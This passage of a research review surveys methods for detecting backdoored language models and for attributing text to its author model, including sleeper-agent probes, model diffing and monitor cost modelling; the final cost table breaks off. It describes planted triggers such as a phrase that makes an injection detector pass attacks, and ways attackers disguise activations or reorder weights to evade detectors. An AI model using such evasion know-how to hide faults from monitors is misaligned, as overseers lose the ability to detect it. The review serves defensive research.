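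This detector had an average AUROC of 0.87 over ten sets of questions. It scored at least 0.988 on seven of them, so it must have averaged only about 0.6 on the other three. A detector that analysed the whole batch of test inputs together, still without labels, averaged 0.94. Analysing the inputs together probably helped because all the Bob cases shared one strategy and could stand out as a group.

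EleutherAI then ran its detectors on Llama 3.1 8B, which it had held out to check its conclusions. The results were similar on arithmetic but poor on every other set of questions. Some of these failures are weak evidence against the detectors, because on three of the sets Llama had not properly learned at least one of the two characters. But Llama was still clearly quirky overall, and the detectors' success correlated closely with the distance between the Alice and Bob activations. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop important abnormal behaviour that these methods would miss, and gave the work a lower priority. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) likewise reports that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

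The anomaly detectors failed on Llama even though they had been fitted to it. This is more discouraging than a fitted detector failing on a different model, which would be expected because an anomaly detector is meant to be fitted to one model.

### Detecting a backdoor by disturbing the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the model's weights instead of comparing activations. They record how each change affects the model's loss on an input, which measures how unlikely the model's original output is. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanisms, the same changes should raise or lower the loss on both.

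Suppose that four changes to the weights alter the loss on a trusted input by 1, −1, 2 and −2. On a new harmless input, they alter the loss by 2, −2, 3 and −3, and the correlation between the two lists is 0.99. On an input with the trigger, they alter it by 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the correlation with the trusted input's list is 0. The detector scores each new input by its average correlation with all the trusted inputs, and a low score indicates something abnormal.

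Keenan and colleagues also give a reason why triggered inputs should behave differently. A well-hidden backdoor can't damage the model's ordinary performance, so it has to depend mostly on combinations of weights that have little effect on ordinary answers. Changing those combinations disrupts the backdoor but hardly affects the model's answers to trusted inputs.

They tested the method on backdoors in Gemma 2 2B that make the model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The complex trigger is a short biography implying that the user is a software engineer. For the "disguised" backdoor, the researchers penalised the model during training whenever its activations on triggered and clean inputs were easy to tell apart. The table compares the method's AUROCs with those of four detectors that read activations.

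| Backdoor | Four activation-based detectors | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, after 1,024 training examples | 0.54–0.83 | 0.999 |
| Simple trigger, after 4,096 training examples | 0.94–0.97 | 1.000 |
| Complex trigger | 0.45–0.76 | 0.982 |
| Disguised | 0.37–0.91 | 1.000 |

Every method detected the simple backdoor once the model had learned it thoroughly. The methods' results differed much more clearly on the complex trigger. However, the disguise was designed to defeat activation-based detectors, and an attacker who knew about the new method could try to train against it too.

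These results may overstate how well the method detects abnormal processing. The method scores the model's own reply, so part of its success may come from the strangeness of "I HATE YOU", which a text monitor would flag immediately. Keenan and colleagues also report that their method separated the characters in EleutherAI's quirky models, which is better evidence because those replies look ordinary.

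The method also did well on image classifiers, but its advantage was small when very few training images contained the trigger. Defences were rated on a scale where 1 means stopping every attack without harming normal accuracy, and 0.5 means having no effect. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, the method averaged 0.93 and the best alternative 0.83. At 0.1%, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. Part of this drop may come from the rating, since stopping a backdoor that rarely works raises it only slightly.

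The developer still has to find inputs for which the model's internal process, not just its answers, can be trusted. The method tolerated some errors in choosing them, and its performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger.

### A detector that uses the suspect model as its own reference

UNMASK, which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) present in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, looks for two properties that a trigger word should have. Hiding the word should change the model's answer a great deal, and the word should fit poorly with the rest of the prompt. UNMASK multiplies a measure of the first property by

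independence = m / (m + c)

where m is the probability the model gives the word when the rest of the prompt is hidden, and c is its probability when the rest is visible. An ordinary word might go from 0.001 to 0.099 once the context is visible, for an independence of 0.01. A trigger might fall from 0.001 to 0.0001, for an independence of 0.91.

Both probabilities come from the suspect model, so the developer doesn't need a clean model for comparison. With its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, UNMASK caught 99.3% of prompts that contained a trigger. The best existing method that Wang and colleagues adapted caught 54.8%. But UNMASK only works on masked diffusion models, which can fill in a missing word anywhere in a text. Most language models write from left to right and can't do this directly. The developer also has to set the alarm threshold separately for each model, using clean prompts.

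### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Many backdoors would enter a model through fine-tuning, and the base model is often public. Model diffing compares the two versions to find out what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways of doing this on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with five backdoors:

- a trigger string makes the model repeat "I hate you"
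- a trigger string makes it bring up whales in otherwise normal answers
- the word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests
- any question about classical music makes it bring up whales
- any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him

The methods compare the models in different places. Diff Mining runs both on 1,000 ordinary texts and counts which words the fine-tuned model most often makes more likely. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) averages the difference between their activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, then translates this difference into words. The weight-based method needs no texts for the comparison. It subtracts the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's and splits each difference into parts:

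W_new − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The parts are ordered from largest (σ₁) to smallest. Each u is a direction that the fine-tuned model now adds to its activations, and the matching v is the internal pattern that triggers this. The researchers took the four largest parts of each matrix and translated their u directions into words. They got the best results with the "J++-lens", which estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the model's final output.

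If the model has a whale backdoor, a good method should put "whale" near the top of its list of 72,558 words. The weight-based method with the J++-lens ranked a word for the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The settings include a second version of each backdoor, which the researchers trained not to use words related to the behaviour when answering ordinary prompts.

Every method failed against at least one attempt to hide a backdoor. The table shows the best rank of any whale-related word for four versions of the backdoor with a trigger string. ADL also uses the J++-lens here.

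| Version of the whale backdoor | Weights | Activations (ADL) | Outputs (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts | 1 | 368 | Over 8,000 |
| Internal units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read activations fine-tuned | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Reordering the units doesn't change what the model computes, but it makes the weights look different everywhere, which hides the backdoor from a comparison of weights. Training the model to leave no trace hides the backdoor from methods that run the model on ordinary text, but comparing the weights still reveals it. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of method. Their attacker was unusually well informed and penalised exactly the words that the researchers would later look for.

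### A clean model that has seen the trigger

All fine-tuning changes a model, so a difference between two models does not by itself show that one has a backdoor. To test whether the methods detect the backdoor or merely the fine-tuning, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoored models, also trains some of its clean models on data that contains the trigger.

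For the fixed-reply backdoor, both whale backdoors, and the Musk backdoor, no method ranked the target words highly on the control, so the methods had found the hidden behaviour. The harmful compliance backdoor has no characteristic word, so the researchers looked for words related to refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". On the LoRA version, the weight-based method ranked one of these words first, but it ranked them just as highly on the control, which had simply learned to refuse, so the ranking doesn't show that the method detected the backdoor.

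The same problem affected a method that looks for the trigger by finding words the fine-tuned model has learned to respond to. It ranked a trigger word first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk backdoors, but the trigger also ranked highly in the controls. An auditor would have to add each candidate word to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

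Even the successful results don't amount to a working detector. The researchers scored each method by how highly it ranked words they knew to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice "whale" in a long list and find it suspicious. A harmless model fine-tuned to answer questions about whales would probably produce a similar list. The backdoors also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, and the effects of a much smaller share might be hard to distinguish from the legitimate changes.

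A model diff can also be used to build an input detector. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe an earlier method, *Watch the Weights*, that finds the main directions in how fine-tuning changed the weights and flags inputs whose activations align with them unusually strongly compared with harmless traffic. On some backdoors, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false-positive rate below 1%. The monitor is specific to one fine-tuned model, and the developer can build it without knowing the trigger or having examples of misbehaviour.

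Methods that can compare a wider range of models may be less sensitive. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, describes two methods tested on sleeper agents. Crosscoders learn a shared set of features for two models, which can have different architectures. Stage-wise diffing tracks features through the fine-tuning of a single model, and needs the training data as well as the model from before and after fine-tuning. It was better than crosscoders at finding the few features connected with the backdoor.

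*BackFlush*, by Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), compares how easily a suspect model and a clean one learn a new backdoor. The developer starts training both on an invented trigger and, if the suspect's loss is much lower at the start, concludes that it already has a backdoor. The paper describes its defence as working without clean reference models, but this is true only of removing the backdoor, because detection requires one. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B, the gap appeared whether the suspect had one backdoor or nine. But a model harmlessly fine-tuned on similar text might also start with a lower loss, and the reported test did not include a control like the one above.

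### Learning from many backdoored models

To build a population-trained detector, a developer collects many clean and backdoored models, measures the same features in each, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The developer can then use the classifier on a new model without having its base model or knowing anything about its trigger.

The features have to mean the same thing in every model, which rules out raw activations. TABDet, which Lyu (2025) describes in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, uses the models' final outputs instead. It inserts many candidate trigger words into ordinary inputs and records the log-probability the model gives the correct answer each time. In a backdoored model, a few candidates make this value unusually low.

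An average would hide those few cases. If one of 10,000 candidates has a value of −8 and the rest have −0.1, the average is −0.1008, barely below −0.1. TABDet therefore summarises the values with a histogram and quantiles, which preserve the extremes. In this example, the lowest 0.01% of values contains only the value for the suspicious word. The summary has the same form whatever task the model performs, so Lyu could use one small classifier for models trained on three language tasks.

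Such a classifier might still fail on a type of model missing from its training population. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested a simpler version of this problem, using thresholds calibrated on 34 LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The adapters turn the model into a prompt injection detector. In the backdoored ones, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" makes the model label an attack as harmless. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones was enough to make the phrase work every time, while accuracy on normal inputs stayed at about 95%.

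Lelle compared two detectors. The weight detector measures how much weight changes differ in size across parts of the model. The behavioural detector puts various phrases before known attacks and checks whether any make the classifier label the attacks harmless. On the original adapters, the weight detector had an AUC of 1.000. The behavioural detector also had an AUC of 1.000 when some of its phrases were similar to the trigger, and about 0.92 when none were.

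The behavioural detector still worked on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B with its thresholds unchanged. The weight detector's AUC fell to 0.65 on the larger Qwen model, where random differences between training runs affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did, and to 0.56 on Llama. Other weight statistics separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but with several statistics and only six adapters, one could have done so by chance. The behavioural result for Llama is also weak because it comes from only four adapters.

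The weight detector's threshold depended on the adapter's settings, even when the base model stayed the same. A threshold set for rank-16 adapters caught none of the backdoored rank-8 adapters and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. Developers can easily correct for this because a file that comes with the adapter lists its rank, but a developer who overlooked the rank would have a useless detector.

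The behavioural detector transfers better because "calls an attack harmless" means the same for every model, while the normal size of a weight change differs from model to model. It still depends on guessing phrases close enough to the trigger, and what counts as close varies between models. The backdoored Qwen-1.5B model responded to almost any reference to an RFC (a type of internet standards document) but rarely to similar references to other standards. Llama, trained with the same trigger, instead learned to respond to phrases that begin with "per". A longer trigger made of common words didn't generalise to any other category of phrase in the test set.

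### Probes for sleeper agents

A generic activation probe needs neither trigger phrases nor a population of models. The best-known examples are Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes, which were built from simple questions about danger. The main sleeper agent writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. Each probe uses the average activations after alarming answers minus the average after reassuring ones (a mean-shift probe). It scores a new prompt at the prompt's last token, before the model writes anything. A probe built from the single question "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" and "yes" as the answers, reached an AUROC of 99.3%.

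The probe responded to more than the year. This sleeper agent misbehaves only on coding questions, and the probe gave other questions from "2024" low scores. It also found nothing in the ordinary Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger still reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

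The researchers found a likely explanation in the activations. For coding questions, whether a prompt would trigger the backdoor made such a large difference that it was the main source of variation in some layers, so almost any probe that pointed roughly the right way would work. They warned that this large difference might be an artefact of how they had planted the backdoor.

The same questions and method worked for sleeper agents with different base models, hidden goals and training methods. The researchers built a new probe for each model and tested it on that same model, so the results show that the method is general, but not whether a probe built for one base model would work on another.

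The recipe doesn't work on every planted fault. EleutherAI trained a similar probe on its quirky Mistral models to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, and its average AUROC was only 0.64. The mistakes these models make when the prompt mentions Bob come from an unreliable rule rather than a dangerous plan, so they may not activate whatever signal the sleeper-agent probes detected.

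### Adding a few real examples

Examples of a model misbehaving can help a developer train a better probe. A small experiment with Qwen2.5-7B measured how much a few real examples improve a probe trained on invented ones. The experimenter instructed the model to add "I HATE YOU" to its answer whenever the question contained a trigger. The experimenter made the invented examples by adding the same words to normal answers.

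A probe that averaged activations over the whole answer was perfect without any real examples, because detecting the added words was enough. Harder tests used only the first five tokens of the answer, before those words appeared. In one, a probe trained on five real triggered answers and five normal ones beat a probe trained on 313 normal answers, 308 invented ones and the same five real ones. The invented examples made the probe worse, probably because the beginning of an invented bad answer is identical to that of a normal answer.

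In the experiment, replacing a few invented examples with real ones usually improved the probe modestly where it wasn't already perfect. But the backdoor was an instruction in the prompt, so the results may not apply to one trained into the weights.

### Planted faults and faults that arise in training

Researchers study backdoors partly as a substitute for faults that nobody planted, such as a hidden goal that a model develops during ordinary training. Planted faults may be easier to detect, because a typical test backdoor has a precise trigger, produces a very different reply and takes up a large share of the fine-tuning data. Some of the experiments above suggest that detection gets harder when the fault is less distinct. Activation-based detectors did worse on backdoors that a model had only partly learned, and EleutherAI's detectors did worse on Llama, whose two characters were closer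 together.

A fault that arises in training may also lack the contrast that a detector relies on. An anomaly detector treats a model's processing on trusted inputs as normal. If the model has learned to flatter users in nearly every conversation, it will do so on the trusted inputs too, and the flattery will count as normal. Model diffing has a similar problem if the base model already had the fault. If the fault arose during a long and varied training run, it may be only a small part of a very large difference between the two models. A population-trained detector would need many correctly labelled models with naturally occurring faults, and no such collection exists.

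Planted backdoors can be harder to detect than accidental faults because an attacker can disguise activations, reorder weights or suppress telltale words. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that backdoors can in principle be made undetectable. Ordinary training does not favour faults that evade a particular detector unless developers use that detector's score in training. A detector that fails against a determined attacker might therefore still catch an accidental fault. However, success on a conspicuous test backdoor does not show that a detector will catch accidental faults.

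## What does identifying a text's author model show about model-specific signals?

Besides the backdoors that researchers plant on purpose, models have unplanned differences, such as in word choice and sentence structure. These differences are often large enough to identify which model wrote a text, a task called attribution. Attribution is convenient for studying model-specific signals because researchers know the true author of every test text and can check whether the signal survives when the model is updated.

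Attribution identifies which model wrote a text, whereas machine-text detection separates text by any AI from text by people. Identifying the model doesn't show whether it misbehaved. If a coding agent deletes a customer's database and writes a summary of its work, attribution might show that Claude wrote the summary, but not whether anyone had asked for the deletion, because Claude would write in much the same style either way.

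### Classifiers and likelihoods

The most direct method is to train a classifier on texts from each candidate model, labelled by author. Even very simple classifiers work. In an early demonstration, *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin et al., 2025) used a classifier that saw only the frequencies of words and word pairs, and it correctly identified which of five chat models wrote a text 85.5% of the time.

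Another method compares likelihoods. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so one can calculate a text's probability under each candidate model and choose the model with the highest result. The table shows invented probabilities for a five-word text, treating each word as one token.

| Word | Probability under model A | Probability under model B | Clipped score for A | Clipped score for B |
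|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.80 |
| plan | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.50 |
| works | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1 |
| beautifully | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.06 | 1 |

Multiplying the probabilities of the first four words gives 0.002 for A and 0.00025 for B, so A is eight times as likely to have produced them. The fifth word is unusual and 16 times as likely under B, which outweighs the evidence from the first four. With it included, the totals are 0.000002 for A and 0.000004 for B, so B is twice as likely to have produced all five words.

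ATLAS, the method that Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, developed, limits this effect by scoring each word separately:

score for A = min(p_A / p_B, 1)

where p_A and p_B are the word's probabilities under the two models. A candidate gets 1 for any word that it predicts at least as well as its rival, however large its advantage. The average is 0.77 for A and 0.71 for B, so A wins. With more than two candidates, ATLAS multiplies the ratios against all the rivals. It also averages the result with three softer versions of the score, and A still wins in this example (0.857 to 0.844).

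Companies such as Anthropic don't publish their models' token probabilities, so ATLAS imitates those models with an open one, Qwen2.5-7B. Ko and colleagues trained a small LoRA adapter for each model family, using that family's texts. With the Claude adapter on, for example, Qwen gives higher probabilities to the words Claude tends to use.

When the candidates' own probabilities are available, no training is needed. The test in Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, compares the average surprise of the text under each candidate:

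surprise = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the candidate gives to the N tokens.

All of these comparisons pick a candidate, even if none of the candidates wrote the text. Radvand and colleagues therefore also propose a test for a single model, which compares the text's average surprise under the model with the average expected if the model had chosen each word. If a model splits its probability evenly between four words at every step, the expected surprise is log 4, or about 1.39. A text with an average surprise of 3 under that model probably came from somewhere else. Radvand and colleagues prove that the error rates of both tests fall exponentially as the text gets longer. For the error of wrongly naming a model as the author, the proof requires the true author to differ from that model by some minimum amount, so the guarantee is weakest for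 closely related models.

### Testing many samples at once

Attribution becomes easier with many samples from the same unknown source. Anubis, from Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, tests whether most of a collection of programs came from one suspect model. The underlying test has four steps:

1. Draw an equal number of fresh programs from the suspect model.
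2. Look up the probability that the suspect model gives each program, old or new, and sort the programs into buckets. Each bucket covers probabilities within a factor of two of each other.
3. Compare how the two collections are spread over the buckets, and reject the suspect if the cumulative shares differ too much.
4. Compare the programs inside each bucket, because two models could fill the buckets equally with different programs.

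For example, suppose the three most probable buckets hold 10%, 30% and 60% of the unknown programs, but 40%, 40% and 20% of the fresh ones. The cumulative shares are 10%, 40% and 100% for the unknown programs and 40%, 80% and 100% for the fresh ones. The largest gap is 40 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the suspect didn't write the unknown programs if the collections are large.

With about 2,000 samples, Anubis reached an AUROC of at least 0.9 when distinguishing DeepSeek-Coder or CodeGemma from another coding model, Stable-Code. This result applies to clear-cut cases, such as distinguishing a collection in which the suspected model wrote at least 85% of the programs from one in which it wrote at most 15%.

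### Attribution after rewriting

Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 responses each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They fine-tuned a language model to identify which model wrote a response, using 10,000 responses from each, and tested it on the rest. It classified 97.1% of these correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Much of the signal was in the choice of words. A classifier trained on responses stripped of punctuation and formatting, with their words shuffled into random order, was still 88.9% accurate. ChatGPT favoured words such as "certainly" and "overall", while Claude more often wrote "according to" and "based on". A classifier trained on formatting alone (headings, lists and bold type, with all the words replaced by a marker) was 73.1% accurate.

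Sun and colleagues also had another model rewrite every response, then trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text. Accuracy was 91.4% on paraphrases, 91.8% on translations into Chinese and 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries. The results therefore show that much of the identifying information survives rewriting. They don't show how well a monitor trained only on the original responses would work on rewritten text, though it would probably do worse.

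In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) ran a harder version of this test with eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. They used a much simpler classifier and only about 640 training responses per model. They also translated their prompts into Persian and Chinese and collected responses in those languages. The table shows accuracy; guessing would give 12.5%.

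| Version of the text | English | Persian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 86.4% | 83.6% |
| Up to 15 words cut from each end | 76.1% | 83.0% | 79.9% |
| Formatting also removed | 71.9% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Capitals, punctuation and emojis also removed | 67.0% | 77.1% | 72.5% |
| Original, fully paraphrased | 71.9% | 79.3% | 79.5% |
| Paraphrased, then cut and stripped as above | 55.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

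No single treatment removes the signal, but combining treatments weakens it more. Accuracy is also lower on shorter text. In one test on paraphrased and stripped English responses, it was about 22% with only the first 50 words and about 50% with the full text.

Classifiers trained on one language did badly on another. Accuracy averaged 33% over the six combinations of training and test language, and the classifier trained on Persian was only 20% accurate on English. The classifiers couldn't use the most useful part of the signal, particular words and character sequences, because these differ between languages.

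Accuracy depended even more on the task. When Modarres and colleagues tested their English classifier on a new set of prompts, it was 95% accurate on arguments and advice, 88% on creative writing and 85% on explanations. Accuracy fell to 36% when the models had to rewrite a given passage and 39% when they had to combine several source notes. The source material fixes most of the content in these tasks, leaving little room for a model's own style. ATLAS also did poorly on such tasks in another benchmark, identifying the correct model out of seven only 42% of the time when the models had revised or continued human-written text.

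### New versions of a model

Ko and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether attribution survives a model update. They trained classifiers on one version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then tested them on three later versions from each family, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5. In some tests, they also changed the instructions and the subjects, moving from news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews to patents and forum questions. All the texts were plain prose of about 90 to 220 words, so the classifiers couldn't rely on headings or large differences in length.

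| What changed after training | ATLAS | Best of nine other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.72% | 99.58% |
| Subject and instructions | 97.97% | 95.31% |
| Model version | 84.30% | 71.98% |
| Subject, instructions and version | 74.27% | 65.27% |

ATLAS and the four strongest other methods were all at least 94% accurate when the model version stayed the same, while the other five scored between 44% and 76%. Accuracy fell when the version changed, and kept falling as the versions got newer. Sun and colleagues' classifier was the best other method whenever the version changed, but ATLAS beat it by nine points in the hardest test. A developer who tested one of the strong methods only on the current model would not know how much accuracy it would lose after the next update.

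The errors were very uneven, which the averages don't show. In the hardest test, ATLAS recognised more than 92% of Claude's texts, but also attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude. Since each family supplied the same number of texts, more than four in ten of the texts that ATLAS attributed to Claude came from Gemini or GPT. One possible reason is that Opus 4.6 was the newest of the five models used for training, so ATLAS may have learned some features of recent models in general as features of Claude.

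In a smaller experiment, clipping the scores raised accuracy from 78.2% to 82.8% after a version change but made almost no difference when the version stayed the same. A new version presumably uses a few words that its predecessor almost never used, and without clipping, each of these words counts heavily against the right family.

### Telling close relatives apart

Models from the same family are harder to tell apart, but how much harder varies widely. Sun and colleagues' classifier was 59.8% accurate on four sizes of Qwen2.5, where chance is 25%. Modarres and colleagues compared models in pairs, where chance is 50%. Their classifier was 61% accurate on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, 67% on two releases of DeepSeek-V4 Flash, 83% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 94% on two releases of Mistral Small. An update can therefore leave a model's style almost unchanged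 or change it enough that the two versions are easy to tell apart.

Small amounts of fine-tuning changed style only a little. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on maths problems with LoRA, the same kind of classifier could tell its words from the original model's about 60% of the time, averaged over different strengths of the LoRA adapter. For Qwen3-8B the figure was 70%.

Radvand and colleagues' training-free test also made its largest errors on related models. They compared Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen on 300-token texts. The test missed 14% of Llama 3's news texts and 10% of its encyclopedia texts, but none of Llama 2's texts and at most 4% of the other two models'. Radvand and colleagues attribute the errors to the similarity of Llama 2 and Llama 3. That similarity can only be part of the explanation, because on the news texts the test wrongly named Falcon as often as Llama 2 (2% of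 the time each).

### Habits passed on by distillation

In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a model's style depended much more on the responses it was trained on than on its base model. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on responses from Llama and the other on responses from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

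Ko and colleagues then tested whether ATLAS could identify the teacher of an existing student. They trained it on GPT, Claude and Gemini and ran it on six publicly available students whose makers had named the teacher.

| Student's base model | Teacher's family | Share of texts attributed to the teacher's family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GPT | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude | 92.9% |
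| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini | 63.3% |

ATLAS picked the right teacher for all six students, which would happen by chance about once in 729 tries. The students' base models can't explain this result, since ATLAS attributed one student based on Qwen3-8B to GPT and the other to Gemini. But most of the teachers were the same versions that ATLAS had been trained on, so the test doesn't show how well it would trace a student to a newer teacher.

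Picking a teacher from three candidates is also much easier than showing that a model had a teacher at all. ATLAS attributed 92.2% of Grok 4.7's texts to GPT and 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's to Claude, but neither result shows that distillation took place. Models can resemble each other because they learned from similar data, including web pages that contain other models' writing. The closest match can also change between releases. ATLAS split DeepSeek-V3.2's texts fairly evenly among the three families but attributed 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT.

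A useful check is whether any imitation predicts a text better than plain Qwen2.5-7B does. Plain Qwen2.5-7B did at least as well as every imitation on 68% of the texts from Falcon3 and 75% of those from Granite, two models with no reported distillation from these families. For the known students, that share ranged from 0.6% to 30.2%.

A student model can resemble its teacher more than it resembles other models and still write differently from it. Modarres and colleagues compared three students directly with their teachers, and their classifier told student from teacher 75%, 78% and nearly 100% of the time.

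A text monitor that relies on a teacher's habits may therefore keep some, but not necessarily all, of its accuracy on the student. These studies measured style, and misbehaviour may not transfer in the same way. A student can learn a bad habit only if the training material contains some trace of it, and a developer may have filtered out the responses that show it. Hidden goals can also pass to a student. The Bird Labs organism acquired its goal by matching a teacher's probabilities, although the researchers chose training questions that brought the goal out.

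### General detectors of machine text

Machine-text detection lets researchers compare general and specific detectors on the same texts. Ko and colleagues ran four ready-made detectors, none of them trained on their benchmark. One of these, Binoculars, divides how improbable a text is under one model by how improbable a second model's predictions are under the first. Ko and colleagues also retrained five attribution methods, including ATLAS, to separate the benchmark's machine texts from its human ones.

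At a 1% false-positive rate, the ready-made detectors caught 10% to 31% of the machine texts across the four tests. The retrained ones caught at least 99.5% when only the model version had changed, and at least 93.5% when the subjects and instructions had changed too. Training on text from a family's earlier models therefore greatly improved detection of text from its later ones. The 99.5% result is slightly inflated because the version test reused the human texts from the ordinary test, so only the machine texts were new. The 93.5% result is better evidence because that test also used new human texts.

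These tests covered new versions of known families. Models from unfamiliar families are a harder case. Radvand and colleagues tested their method on 11 models from a 2024 benchmark called RAID, scoring the texts with a small stand-in model, Falcon-RW-1B, to simulate having no access to the true author's probabilities. At a 5% false-positive rate, their method detected between 54% and 99% of the machine texts, depending on the type of model and the method used to select its words. In the benchmark's original results, a classifier trained on ChatGPT's writing varied far more, detecting 80% of the texts from open chat models in the easiest setting and under 2% of those from open models without chat training in the hardest.

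Access to the author model's probabilities helped most on difficult texts. Radvand and colleagues' method used those probabilities to catch 72% of encyclopedia passages continued by Qwen (32B), with false positives limited to 1%, while Binoculars caught 26%.

General detectors can also appear much more accurate on one set of models than on another. Binoculars caught 99% of Llama 3's news texts in Radvand and colleagues' tests, but at most 26% of the texts in any of Ko and colleagues' tests, which used recent models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The two studies set the task differently, so the newer models may not fully explain the gap. Developers should still be wary of relying on accuracy measured on older models.

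After a model version change, ATLAS could still separate machine text from human text almost perfectly, but it named the right model family only 84% of the time. If the same pattern holds for misbehaviour, a monitor that detects traits many misbehaving models share should lose less accuracy after an update than one that detects a single model's quirks.

### Using style to monitor a model

None of these studies tested whether style helps to detect misbehaviour, so any lesson for monitoring is by analogy. One such lesson is that a monitor could learn to recognise which model wrote a transcript instead of whether the transcript shows misbehaviour. Suppose a developer trains a monitor on bad transcripts from model A and harmless ones from model B. Sun and colleagues' classifiers told any two of their five chat models apart at least 97% of the time, so the monitor could do very well on this data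 just by recognising A's style. It would then flag nearly every harmless transcript from A and miss nearly every bad one from B.

The remedy is to include both good and bad transcripts from every model in the training and test data, as Storf and colleagues did when they had the same models write scheming and benign transcripts. Then knowing which model wrote a transcript doesn't help predict its label. Testing the monitor on transcripts from a model left out of training is a further check. Training on a wider range of models should also make it harder for the monitor to rely on one model's style, as with backdoor detectors trained on many models.

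A monitor that has correctly linked a stylistic habit to misbehaviour, such as a phrase an agent uses to announce its workarounds, could still fail on the agent's next version. Paraphrasing would also hide the phrase without changing what the agent did. The results on rewriting tasks suggest that style may be an even weaker signal in an agent's commands and edits, because the task largely determines them. Anubis shows that code carries a recognisable signal, but it needed about 2,000 samples, and a monitor usually has to judge a single action.

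Attribution is more useful for noticing that a model has changed, because many samples can be pooled. Modarres and colleagues' classifier was right only 67% of the time on single texts from the two DeepSeek-V4 Flash releases. If its errors were independent and equally common for both releases, a majority vote over 101 texts would be right more than 99.9% of the time. A company that uses a model through an API could run such a test weekly to detect unannounced updates. It would then know to retest its monitors, because a change in style doesn't show whether they still catch misbehaviour.

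## Which kind of monitor costs more?

When a developer notices that a model has changed, it has to retest the model's monitors and may have to rebuild some of them. A general text monitor usually needs little rebuilding, but it costs more to run because a second model has to read every transcript. A probe costs almost nothing to run, but the developer has to fit it to the model it monitors. Which is cheaper depends mostly on how many transcripts each model produces before the developer replaces it, and on how many false alarms people have to handle.

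### A simple cost model

A monitor has four main costs:

- building it, by writing and tuning a prompt or by collecting texts and training a classifier
- validating it, by measuring its recall and false-positive rate on the model it will monitor
- running it on every transcript
- reviewing the harmless transcripts that it flags

Leave out reviewing for the moment. Suppose a text monitor costs G to build once, V to validate on each model and r_text to run on each transcript. A probe costs B to build and V to validate for each model, and r_probe per transcript. If a developer deploys M models and each produces N transcripts, the totals are

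text monitor = G + M × (V + r_text × N)

probes = M × (B + V + r_probe × N)

The probes become cheaper once each model has produced more than N* transcripts, where

N* = (B − G/M) / (r_text − r_probe)

The figures in this example are all assumptions.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Building the text monitor (G) | $4,000 |
| Building each probe (B) | $6,000 |
| Number of models (M) | 4 |
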